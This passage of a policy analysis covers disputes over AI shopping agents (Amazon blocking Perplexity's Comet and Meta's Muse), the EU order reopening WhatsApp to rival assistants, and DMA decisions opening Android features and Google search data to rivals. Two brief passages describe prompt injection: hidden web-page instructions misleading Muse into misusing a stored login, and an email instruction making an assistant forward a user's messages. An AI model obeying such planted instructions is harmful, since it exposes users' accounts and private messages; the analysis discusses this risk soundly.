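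Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Comet uses the customer's computer, but Muse runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in the cloud. It opens its own browser there and pays with a card number generated for each purchase. It asks the user before spending money or sending an email, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*.

Amazon asked Meta, a business partner in other areas, to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon started blocking the agent. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

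According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, and that the agent does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon also said that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, and accused the agent of scraping account data. Meta did not respond to three news organisations that asked about the block.

When it launched Muse, Meta had said that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because anything a user shares goes into secure storage that lets the agent use it without seeing it. The two companies could both be right, since Meta may keep the password where the AI model cannot read it and still hold a working login to the customer's Amazon account. Secure storage makes the password harder to steal, but it does not stop the agent from misusing the login if hidden instructions on a web page mislead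 it.

Amazon would probably have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than against Perplexity. Muse's browser contacts Amazon from a machine in the cloud, as Power Ventures' systems contacted Facebook, and Amazon has clearly refused permission. Meta could reply that the customer still gives the order and that Muse is only a tool. It would then have to argue for a narrower reading of *Power Ventures*, a precedent it won when it was called Facebook. Amazon did not need to win this argument to keep Muse out, because it could block the agent on its own servers.

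### Why the ruling gives agents no right of entry

The court ruled in August that Perplexity probably did not break the hacking laws, but it did not require Amazon to serve Perplexity's agent. Amazon may still try to detect the agent, interrupt it with security checks or refuse its requests. If Perplexity gets around these blocks, it risks further legal claims.

A company can lose access to data for breaching a user agreement even if its scraping does not violate the CFAA. hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data did not violate the law. The lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray recounted.

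Amazon may find a contract claim against Perplexity harder to prove because its Conditions of Use are an agreement with customers. It would need to show that Perplexity also agreed to them, perhaps through accounts of its own, or wrongfully led customers to break them. Ticketmaster won a similar dispute in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. Commenting on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asked whether that case suggests Amazon should win on other grounds. He also noted that courts have not said how much a developer must do before becoming legally responsible for what its users' software does.

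Amazon can enforce its terms more easily against customers than against Perplexity. The panel held that it is the user who accesses Amazon, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A company that buys office supplies on Amazon might stop using Comet after one warning that its Amazon account could be closed. The ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of lawsuit, but its customers still bear some of the risk. Goldman worried that people could face serious legal risk if they had to check each site's permission before an ordinary visit, though he accepted that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

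### Amazon's reasons and its own shopping agent

Amazon has good reasons to want agents to identify themselves. Stores detect fraud partly by watching for unusual behaviour, and an unlabelled agent could look like a thief using a customer's account. Amazon's advertisers also pay only for ads that people see, according to an argument reported by RetailWire. If an agent loads a page with ten paid listings, Amazon needs to know that no person saw them to avoid charging for them. Agents that accurately identified themselves would solve this problem without Amazon having to exclude them.

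Developers have reason to fear that labeling their agents would get them blocked. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added rules against two OpenAI crawlers, including one that fetches live web pages to answer ChatGPT users' questions. Those rules work because the crawlers announce their names. Requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore make them easier to exclude, unless sites also had to admit agents that meet reasonable conditions.

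Passwords are a stronger objection, especially to Muse, which stores logins in the cloud. Comet can use a session that the customer has already opened, so Perplexity does not need the password. Amazon could remove much of the danger by issuing limited access tokens, which might let an agent order up to $100 of goods a month but not change the delivery address. Many American banks have moved apps from customers' passwords to tokens for the same reason. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store altogether, which went further than its complaints about labels and passwords required.

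Amazon defended this by comparing Muse to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's choice about whether to take part. Amazon's own conduct weakens the comparison. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) described how Amazon's Buy for Me tool copied the listings of a stationery seller who did not sell on Amazon, then placed orders with her for Amazon's customers. She had not agreed to take part, and some customers complained. The tool did identify itself to some extent, since she recognised the orders by their "buyforme.amazon" email addresses. Amazon said the number of products available through Buy for Me had grown from 65,000 at launch to more than half a million.

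Amazon also offers a direct substitute for the agents it blocks. In May 2026 it replaced its Rufus assistant with Alexa for Shopping, which draws on the customer's shopping history and can fill a basket and automate routine purchases. Perplexity argued in court that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools and its advertising income, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" and can't be persuaded to buy extra products.

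An invented example shows how Amazon could profit from blocking an agent. Suppose Amazon earns $8 on an order that a customer places by hand, $6 from the sale and $2 from advertising. An outside agent sees no ads, and 30% of the time it finds the item cheaper at another shop and buys it there. An order that starts with the agent therefore earns Amazon an average of $4.20 (0.7 × $6). Blocking the agent is profitable if customers still place more than 52.5% (4.20/8) of those orders on Amazon by hand. If the agent never bought elsewhere, the threshold would be 75%.

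The example shows that Amazon could want to keep out even a perfectly safe agent. It does not prove that Amazon's security concerns are insincere, since a store with no advertising might also block an agent that kept customers' passwords. The appeals judges found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, but they were considering Comet, and no court has tested the evidence about Muse.

American competition law rarely forces a company to deal with its rivals, so Perplexity and Meta would struggle to use this conflict of interest to win a right to shop on Amazon. Customers in the European Union have somewhat more leverage because the Digital Markets Act, which covers Amazon's marketplace, lets them ask Amazon to send their order history continuously to an outside agent. The agent could learn which printer paper the office buys and compare prices elsewhere, but it could not place the order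 on Amazon.

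## WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

In 2026 Meta shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. The European Commission investigated whether the exclusion broke the law, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to readmit the assistants free of charge during the investigation. The American courts in the Amazon case instead considered whether Perplexity broke the law by accessing Amazon's service. Amazon also blocked Meta's own Muse agent in September 2026.

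### What the WhatsApp Business API gives an assistant

The WhatsApp Business API connects a company's systems to WhatsApp. A shop can use it to send order notifications or answer customers' questions. An AI assistant on the API has a phone number, like any other contact. When a user writes to that number, WhatsApp passes the message to the developer's server, which sends back a reply. Meta calls these replies service messages and allows them only within 24 hours after the user writes.

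The assistant receives only what the user sends to its number. If the company owner from the earlier example agreed on a price with a supplier on WhatsApp, the assistant could not search that chat, and the owner would have to forward the message. The API therefore gives developers much less data than Slack's does. Developers value it because WhatsApp's existing users can try an assistant there without installing another app.

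Schrepel (2026) takes the early history in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* from the Commission's decision. Meta opened its WhatsApp API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, launched on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for service messages.

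### From a ban to a fee

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the API's terms to exclude AI developers whose main product on WhatsApp was the AI itself. A shop could still use a language model for customer service. The new clause, as the Italian Competition Authority quoted it, let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" when AI counted as the main product. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, which left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

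More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, according to WABetaInfo. OpenAI told them to link their WhatsApp number to a ChatGPT account before the deadline if they wanted to keep their conversations, because WhatsApp offered no way to export the chat.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it more prominence than competing services. The authority added the new terms to the case in November, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them. The order protected access to 37 million Italian WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban, but on 16 February 2026 it began charging assistant providers for each reply to an Italian user.

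The Commission had opened its own case on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. On 9 February it sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the charges a company must answer. Meta replied on 2 March and announced two days later that rivals could return across the EEA if they paid a fee for each message.

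In April the Commission sent Meta supplementary charges, arguing that the fee had the same effect as the ban. It also extended its case to Italy in cooperation with the Italian authority, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. Meta then waived the fee for a month from 13 May so the two sides could discuss a settlement.

The order of 9 June requires Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free service messages. Meta had five working days to comply and must keep those terms until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

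### What the fee would have cost a rival

Meta set the fee at between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country. The user's own messages cost the developer nothing. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) explains that an assistant that answers one prompt with three messages incurs three charges. For a 30-day month, the bill for one user would be:

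| How the person uses the assistant | Charged messages | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions a day, one message per answer | 60 | €2.94 | €7.94 |
| Ten questions a day, one message per answer | 300 | €14.70 | €39.69 |
| Ten questions a day, three messages per answer | 900 | €44.10 | €119.07 |

A start-up with 100,000 users who each asked two questions a day would owe Meta between €294,000 and €794,000 a month, before paying for any computing. Most people use assistants without paying, so the start-up would have little income to cover that bill. A user who asked ten questions a day could cost it more than the roughly €20 a month that leading assistants charge for a basic subscription.

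eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* noted that conversations with assistants often run to dozens of messages. A developer could reduce the bill by sending one long answer instead of several short ones or by limiting free questions. Either change would make its assistant less pleasant to use than Meta AI, which does not face the charge as an outside cost.

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, told reporters that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The Commission therefore treated it as a refusal of access. The figures in the table support this view for free assistants with active users, but less well for a paid assistant whose subscribers use WhatsApp only occasionally, since a €20 monthly subscription would cover 60 messages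 even at the highest rate.

The fee also applied only to AI developers. In the spring of 2026, a shop that answered a customer's question through the API paid nothing for the service message, while Luzia would have paid at least €0.0490 for the same kind of message. If Meta had only wanted to recover the cost of carrying messages, it would have had reason to charge both.

### The two conditions for an interim order

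The Commission brought the case under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids firms to abuse a dominant position. Because such investigations can take years, Regulation 1/2003, which governs them, lets the Commission issue a temporary order if the firm appears at first sight to have broken the law and competition faces an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Commission had used this power only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

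Meta is also a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but the Commission could not easily use that law here. The DMA requires gatekeepers to open their messaging services to rival messaging services, but the law firm Steptoe pointed out that this duty does not cover AI assistants on the Business API.

On the first condition, the Commission found that Meta had apparently been dominant in consumer messaging apps across the EEA since at least January 2023. It relied on WhatsApp's many European users and on network effects, since people who leave WhatsApp without their contacts lose touch with them. It then found that Meta had apparently abused this position by refusing access to a service it had built for outside companies and already opened to them.

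The second condition concerns the market for assistants, where the Commission thought newcomers could still challenge large firms. An assistant that loses a route to users also loses the data and income those users would have brought, and it may be too far behind to recover by the time of a final decision. Ribera warned that the market could "tip" towards a few firms, as other digital markets had. Steptoe noted that the Broadcom order had already established that the harm can build up gradually.

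The evidence that WhatsApp dominates messaging is stronger than the evidence that AI assistants need access to it. Even if all 50 million people who had tried ChatGPT on WhatsApp used it there every month, they would be less than 5% of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users. Schrepel does not list Claude among the assistants that joined WhatsApp, yet Claude became the third-largest assistant in the world.

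WhatsApp probably matters more to a company such as Luzia, which launched there and lacks a famous name to draw people to its own app. The Commission's case is strongest for companies of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) describes the danger that Meta would irreparably marginalise "smaller competitors".

### Meta's objections

Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying, when Italy issued its order, that AI chatbots had "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support". The claim is plausible, because someone who chats with an assistant every day generates far more messages than someone who asks a shop about one delivery. But a limit on messages per minute would have dealt with the strain more directly than a ban, and Meta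 offered to carry the same traffic once rivals paid. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the Commission's full decision, published on 20 October 2026, rejected technical pressure as a justification.

Meta also objected that the Commission had let OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, which it called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", as ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported. The objection about large companies has some merit, since OpenAI and Microsoft could afford a reasonable fee. However, small companies were among the first to complain to the Commission, including Agentik, a French start-up, and the Interaction Company, which makes an assistant called Poke.

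Meta's claim about subsidies was weak at first, because other businesses did not pay for service messages either. It became stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta resumed charging all other businesses for them. A European shop now pays to answer a customer on WhatsApp, while OpenAI does not.

The order does not settle what Meta could lawfully charge. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set a price of zero. Access was free before the dispute, so the Commission could restore the earlier terms without calculating a fair fee. It will probably have to address the question of fees in its final decision, and a fee that covered only the cost of carrying messages would be much harder to describe as a refusal.

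### Whether access must be indispensable

Meta's broadest argument was that AI assistants can reach people in other ways, including through app stores, operating systems and websites, according to PYMNTS's *EU Tells Meta to Allow Room for Rival AI Assistants*. Under an older line of EU cases, that argument might have been enough for Meta to win.

In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm must share such a facility only under strict conditions, including that rivals cannot do without it. The small publisher could still use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient. An AI assistant that can reach users through an app store is in a similar position to the small publisher.

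In February 2025 the Court limited that rule in *Android Auto*, a case about Google's refusal to admit an electric-car charging app to its system for car dashboards. The Court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant firm developed its platform for others to use. The Commission first applied this reasoning in the WhatsApp decision. It stated that "access does not need to be indispensable" and instead examined whether Meta departed from normal competition in a way that could exclude rivals. Under this test, the existence of app stores can still suggest that the harm is small, but it does not defeat the case by itself.

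The Commission has therefore used Meta's past supply of access in a new way. Schrepel compared the decision with earlier cases in which dominant firms stopped supplying existing customers, including *Commercial Solvents* (1974). Past supply was one fact to weigh under the stricter test in those cases, but in the WhatsApp case it helped the Commission set that test aside.

Critics worry about the effect on other platforms. Chilling Competition (2025), a competition law blog, argued that a dominant firm that deals with outsiders in one market can no longer rely on the indispensability requirement when it refuses them in another. This could affect many digital platforms, since many are partly open and partly closed. A messaging service that had never admitted outside companies would keep the protection of *Bronner*, which Meta lost by opening its API, so other firms might prefer to keep their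 APIs closed.

The Commission answered that a duty to share could not discourage Meta's investment, because Meta had already decided to build the API and open it. This answer works for WhatsApp but not for platforms that firms have yet to build. Those firms could reduce their risk by publishing limits and prices from the start, though a dominant firm's prices could still be abusive. The reasoning would apply to Slack's ban on stored copies only if Slack were dominant, which is doubtful while it competes with Microsoft Teams.

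Steptoe expected the main case to depend on whether the API is indispensable or just attractive. The decision's reasoning suggests otherwise, but the EU courts may not accept it. In an earlier interim order, in 2001, the Commission required IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales in Germany, to license its map of sales areas to competitors. Within months an EU court suspended the order because its legal basis was seriously open to doubt and the harm was not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew it.

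Meta is in a weaker position than IMS Health was. IMS's competitors were asking for a licence they had never held, while the AI assistants had used WhatsApp for up to two and a half years before the policy change. *Android Auto* also gives the Commission a precedent it lacked in 2001. But Meta can still argue, as IMS did, that its rivals could recover if Meta eventually lost.

### The appeal and the return of ChatGPT

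Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, say the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission order, and Meta's price list still showed no charge in the EEA in mid-October.

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the EEA on 13 July, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reported. Users can send it text, pictures and voice messages without an account, or link an account to keep the same history in WhatsApp and ChatGPT. OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT* mentions usage limits.

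The timing of OpenAI's return only partly supports the Commission's view of the fee. OpenAI could have paid to return in March but did not. It also stayed away during the free month that began on 13 May, so it probably wanted assurance that access would last as well as a lower price. It may have had a tactical reason to wait, since paying would have weakened the argument that the fee shut rivals out. Its return is weak evidence that the order has helped smaller companies, which have less money to spend on a channel that Meta may close again if it wins.

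Outside the EEA, Meta admits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it. Since March, its price list has included Brazil among the countries where it must admit them, although Meta had earlier cited a Brazilian court's dismissal of a similar complaint. It charges for each message there. In Türkiye, it has admitted them free of charge since 15 October. Whether a developer can offer its assistant to a WhatsApp user, and what Meta charges the developer, therefore depend on the country code of the user's phone number.

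## Android and Google Search under the EU's access rules

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted two binding decisions that set out what Google must share under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). One gives rival AI assistants access to Android features that Google's Gemini uses. The other gives rival search engines, including some AI chatbots, access to Google's search data. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission had to find that Meta appeared to be dominant and that its rivals faced urgent harm. It needed neither finding for Google, because the DMA already requires gatekeepers to share certain features and data.

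### How the DMA works

Ordinary competition cases against large platforms can take a decade to change anything for rivals, which is why the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022. The European Commission decides which companies are gatekeepers and which of their services the law covers. At the end of 2025 it supervised 23 services from seven gatekeepers, according to its annual report: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The Google services covered include Android, Search, Chrome, Maps and YouTube, and Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.

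Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give rivals free and effective access to its operating system. The gatekeeper may protect the system's integrity, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. Article 6(11) requires the gatekeeper of a search engine to share ranking, query, click and view data with rival search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising personal data. Users' right to move their own data is covered separately, in Article 6(9).

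These rules are short, the systems they cover are complicated, and a gatekeeper can comply in ways that help nobody. The Commission can therefore open "specification proceedings" to set out exactly what the gatekeeper must do. It opened the two Google proceedings on 27 January 2026, with six months to finish them, and published draft measures for comment in April. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decisions bind Google but do not find that it broke the law, so they carry no fine. Google would risk a fine if it did not comply with them.

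### What an assistant needs from a phone

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), and Google gives Gemini almost exclusive access to many of the features a capable assistant needs. The Commission's decision covers 11 features in four groups that follow the steps of carrying out a request.

Suppose the company owner from the earlier example is driving and wants an assistant not made by Google to pay the printer's invoice. Gemini responds to "Hey Google" even when the screen is off, because a low-power chip in the phone listens continuously for the phrase. Google has kept other developers' wake words off this chip, so the owner would normally have to pick up the phone and open the other assistant's app. A long press on the home button opens Gemini or Google's Circle to Search, which can read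 whatever is on the screen. The decision lets the owner choose another assistant for either the wake word or the long press.

The assistant then needs context to work out which invoice the owner means. Android apps can place data in AppSearch, a shared database on the phone, but only the default assistant can search it, and only one app can hold that role. Google's Magic Cue also uses context, without waiting for a request. If the owner's partner asks about a flight in a chat, Magic Cue can show the flight number from the owner's email. With the owner's consent, rivals will be able to search AppSearch, offer similar suggestions and receive live data from the microphone, camera and screen.

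Once it has found the invoice, the assistant has to act in other apps. Android provides two methods, and Google has reserved both for its own services. App Functions lets developers offer specific actions, such as "send a message" or "schedule a meeting", that an assistant can request directly. Computer Control lets an assistant operate an app in a separate virtual window, tapping and typing as a person would, while the owner uses the phone for something else. The assistant could read the amount in the accounting app and enter it in the banking app even if neither developer had added support for assistants.

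All of this takes computing resources. A model that runs on the phone can respond faster than one in a data centre, works offline and keeps data on the device. An assistant also has to keep running in the background, where Android controls how much memory and processing time each app gets. The decision requires Google to apply the same rules to rivals' apps as to its own, and guarantees rivals equal access to the Gemini Nano models built into Android. The economist Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, wrote that Google kept the system service that hosts these models for itself. But according to the Commission, outside developers could already use the models and only lacked a guarantee of the same performance.

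| What the assistant needs | Feature | Can Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| To be summoned | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| | Always-on wake word | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' data on the phone | Yes |
| | Context-aware suggestions | Yes |
| | Live microphone, camera and screen data | No |
| To act | Structured actions in apps | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Yes |
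| | Control of system settings | Yes |
| Computing resources | Android's built-in models | No |
| | The assistant's own models on the phone | No |
| | Running in the background | No |

Google must open all of these features free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It cannot require a rival to be the default assistant before giving it access, and when Google's own services get a new function of these features, rivals must get it too.

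Other firms could still refuse the owner's agent, because the decision binds Google and not the developers of other apps. An accounting supplier can decline to offer actions through App Functions. The agent could get around that with screen automation, but the supplier could try to detect and block it, as Amazon blocked Muse. Google must make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available to assistants on the device. It can probably still charge for agents that reach Gmail and Drive through its servers, as it plans to do from 2027, so the same request could be free from the owner's phone but cost money from an agent in the cloud.

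### Who certifies the assistants

Google may limit five of the features to "Qualified AI assistants", the decision's term for assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, lists some of the conditions Google can set. The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what a user wants, and its developer must have protected it against the main risks of agents. The developer must also keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have a process for monitoring the assistant.

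Google has to turn these broad conditions into a working test without adding commercial conditions. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment can take up to four weeks, so an assistant that applies on the first day should have an answer about two months before Google has to open the features.

Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objected that the decision does not say how strong this evidence must be, and noted that Google's automated checks for harmful apps have wrongly flagged safe ones.

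A quick suspension can be the right response. If researchers found that a hidden instruction in an email made a rival assistant forward the user's messages, Google could cut off its access the same day and protect every user. If the same attack worked on Gemini, Google would have a commercial reason to suspend the rival and quietly repair its own product. Someone outside Google would need to test both assistants to know whether Google had treated them alike.

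The choice of restricted features is also odd as a privacy measure. With the user's consent, an uncertified assistant can receive live microphone audio, but it needs a certificate to change the screen's brightness. The restrictions depend more on what an assistant can search and do than on how sensitive the data is. Without certification, the owner's assistant could answer to its name and see the screen, but it could not search other apps' stored data for the invoice or operate the banking app. Wolters Kluwer concluded that the restricted features "happen to align almost exactly" with those most valuable to a rival.

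Accounts of the decision differ on dates and on the number of features. The April draft had 13 features. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 in the final version because the Commission dropped the separate feature for proactive suggestions, which rivals can still offer through the context-aware feature. The Commission counts 11 because it now treats access to Google's own apps as part of structured actions.

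The Commission's press release says that users will start to benefit in July 2027, while its detailed explanation sets a legal deadline of 1 August 2027, or the release of Android 18 if that comes first. The draft had set 1 January 2027 for most features. Only the ability to keep several wake words active at once can wait until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, because the listening chip has little memory and can run only a few sound models. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None* pointed out that the draft let Google limit the number of wake words to what the chip could handle but set no minimum.

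### Why Apple got stricter terms

The Commission gave Apple much less control in March 2025, when it specified how Apple must open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. It held that a gatekeeper may not choose which third parties benefit from Article 6(7). It also found that EU legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access, leaving system integrity as the only ground.

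Apple can still take measures to protect that integrity, but they must be strictly necessary, proportionate and based on transparent, non-discriminatory criteria. They must also apply equally to Apple's own services and be verifiable by outsiders, and Apple must notify the Commission at least four weeks in advance. Apple cannot refuse a company merely because Apple does not trust it, since the Commission considered trust a subjective judgment that nobody else could check.

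Google's certification programme is hard to reconcile with this. Whether a developer's processes for monitoring its assistant are good enough is largely a question of trust, and the programme covers privacy and security as well as integrity. Wolters Kluwer thought the most likely explanation was that the Commission sees agents as a different kind of risk from a smartwatch. That is reasonable, because a faulty smartwatch might expose a notification, while a faulty agent with screen automation could empty a bank account. The difference justifies a test, but not leaving so much of it to Google. In banking, by contrast, a public regulator usually decides which apps may connect to customers' accounts.

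The final decision also makes Google's compliance harder to check. For some features, the draft required Google to open a particular API, which any developer could call and compare with its documentation. For wake words and actions, the final version mostly describes the result Google must achieve. The Commission may therefore have to give Gemini and a rival the same tasks and, if the rival is slower, work out whether the cause is Android, the phone's chip or the rival's own software. Google must also publish fewer of its progress reports, so outside developers will have less information to help them spot problems and complain.

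### The case for opening Android

Scott Morton's paper for Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, covers the April draft, not the final decision, but its main argument applies to both. Most people carry one phone, so the company that controls its operating system controls how rival assistants reach them. If a rival cannot respond to a wake word, search the user's apps or act in them, people will judge it a worse product even if its model is better.

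The paper compares this with how Google kept its monopoly in search. Google paid Apple about 36% of its revenue from searches on Apple devices to be the default search engine, and it required Android manufacturers to preinstall Google Search. A US court found that these deals deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve. Scott Morton fears that Google could gain a similar advantage from users' interactions with Gemini, and that the market could tip before a competition case ended. She also expects that guaranteed access to European users would encourage investment in European AI companies.

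Audience figures for ChatGPT and Claude show that the market has not tipped towards Google so far. But most of those users ask their assistants questions, which an ordinary app can handle well. Access to Android matters more for agents that carry out tasks across several apps, so rivals' success in chat does not show that they can do without that access. The rules' effect on European investment is harder to predict, because OpenAI and Anthropic will get the same access as a start-up in Paris and already have far more users.

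Google could also give rivals equal treatment by taking features away from Gemini. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) called this the easiest way to comply, since the DMA compares rivals' access with what Google's own services get. Google seems unlikely to remove the features entirely, because they are one of Gemini's main attractions for the majority of European phone users. It is more plausible that Google would delay new features in Europe until it had also prepared them for rivals. Apple has already delayed its new Siri in the EU, blaming the DMA.

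Scott Morton recommended a separate investigation of Apple's agreement to build its next models on Gemini, for which Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year. If Apple then closed the iPhone to other assistants, Google's models would have a privileged position on both major phone systems. She argued that using another company's model would not free Apple from its duties under Article 6(7).

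### The case that open access creates insecurity

Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) made the opposite case in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, written for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, in early April, before the Commission had published its draft. They argued that the DMA conflicts with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The Act follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program should get only the access it needs, but Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google to give outsiders the same deep access as Gemini. They called the two requirements "structurally irreconcilable".

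This overstates the conflict. How much access a program needs depends on its task, and an assistant that the owner has asked to find an invoice needs the same access whether Google or another company made it. If Gemini's access is compatible with the Cyber Resilience Act, the same access for an equally secure rival should be too. But a rival may be less secure, and each additional company with deep access gives attackers another target.

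They also compared the measures to the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update from a trusted security company crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, but none of the 11 Android features gives an assistant that level of access. Their warning about agents is stronger because the DMA does not automatically revise access rights as the technology changes, so rules written for voice assistants will also apply to agents that plan long tasks and make payments.

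Năsulea and Năsulea proposed tiers of access. Any app would get ordinary access, but deep access would require security certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, and users would decide which assistants to admit. The Commission partly met their concerns, as its final decision includes both a certificate for the most powerful features and the user's consent. However, it left certification mainly to Google instead of basing it on the Cyber Resilience Act.

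Apple also opposed the April draft, warning in its consultation response of "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", including accidental recordings by assistants that listen for a wake word (Apple, 2026). Apple has relevant expertise, but it also has reason to resist a precedent that the Commission could apply to the iPhone.

### Which search data Google must share

Search engines use people's choices to improve their rankings. If most people who search for "VAT deadline small company" skip the first two results and stay on the third, the engine can move that page up. Google sees far more of these choices than anyone else, and Article 6(11) is meant to share some of that advantage with its rivals. Google had already offered them data, but the Commission considered the offer ineffective. Under the new decision, Google must anonymise and share the same data it collects to improve its own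 search engine.

AI chatbots that can search the web are now eligible for the data. EU law defines a search engine broadly, as a service that searches, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format, including a written answer. Like a search engine, a chatbot has to choose among pages, and records of people's clicks can help it decide which few to read before answering. The data will be less useful for training models. Năsulea and Năsulea argued that recipients may not lawfully train models on data shared to improve search, although they doubted that anyone could enforce this limit across dozens of companies.

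The decision matters most for general-purpose assistants, where the French competition authority thought the data barrier was highest. It would help an outside agent find the tax authority's current invoice rules, but it would not help the agent find the owner's invoice.

Anonymisation largely determines how much the data is worth. Removing names is not enough to hide who users are, because people search for their own street, employer and illnesses. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search records with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one user from her queries. A common safeguard is to share only queries that many different people have typed. The table shows an invented case in which a rival has 1% of Google's traffic and each search comes from a different person.

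| Searches for the phrase on Google each month | Searches the rival sees | Shared if at least 50 people typed it | Shared if at least 1,000 people typed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 1 | Almost always 0 | No | No |

The rival gains most from phrases like the one with 200 searches, which are too rare for it to learn from alone but common enough to hide an individual. It hardly needs help with the most common phrase, and no safe rule would release the rarest one. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore remove most of the benefit. Năsulea and Năsulea cited evidence from the American case that Google's proposed method would have left out about 99% of queries. If that figure counts different phrases rather than total searches, the remaining 1% could still account for a large share of traffic, but it would consist mainly of phrases that rivals already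 see often.

The Commission developed a method with several layers of protection, in consultation with privacy experts, and can change it after independent evaluation. Google may also check whether sending data to a particular company would pose serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. This check addresses the concern that a small search engine might protect the data less well than Google does, but it also has Google make another judgment about its own competitors.

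Android access is free, but search companies must pay for Google's search data under the Commission's formula. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027. The price could determine who benefits, as the WhatsApp fee did, because a small search engine has fewer users to spread the cost over.

Google appealed both decisions in September 2026. It objected that they would make it "share people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" and weaken Android's security, according to *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026). *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the company also warned of lasting damage. That argument is stronger for search than for Android, because if Google won its appeal, it could close an Android feature again but could not undo what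 rivals had learned from its data. Google has to comply on time unless the court suspends the decisions.

### The American search remedy

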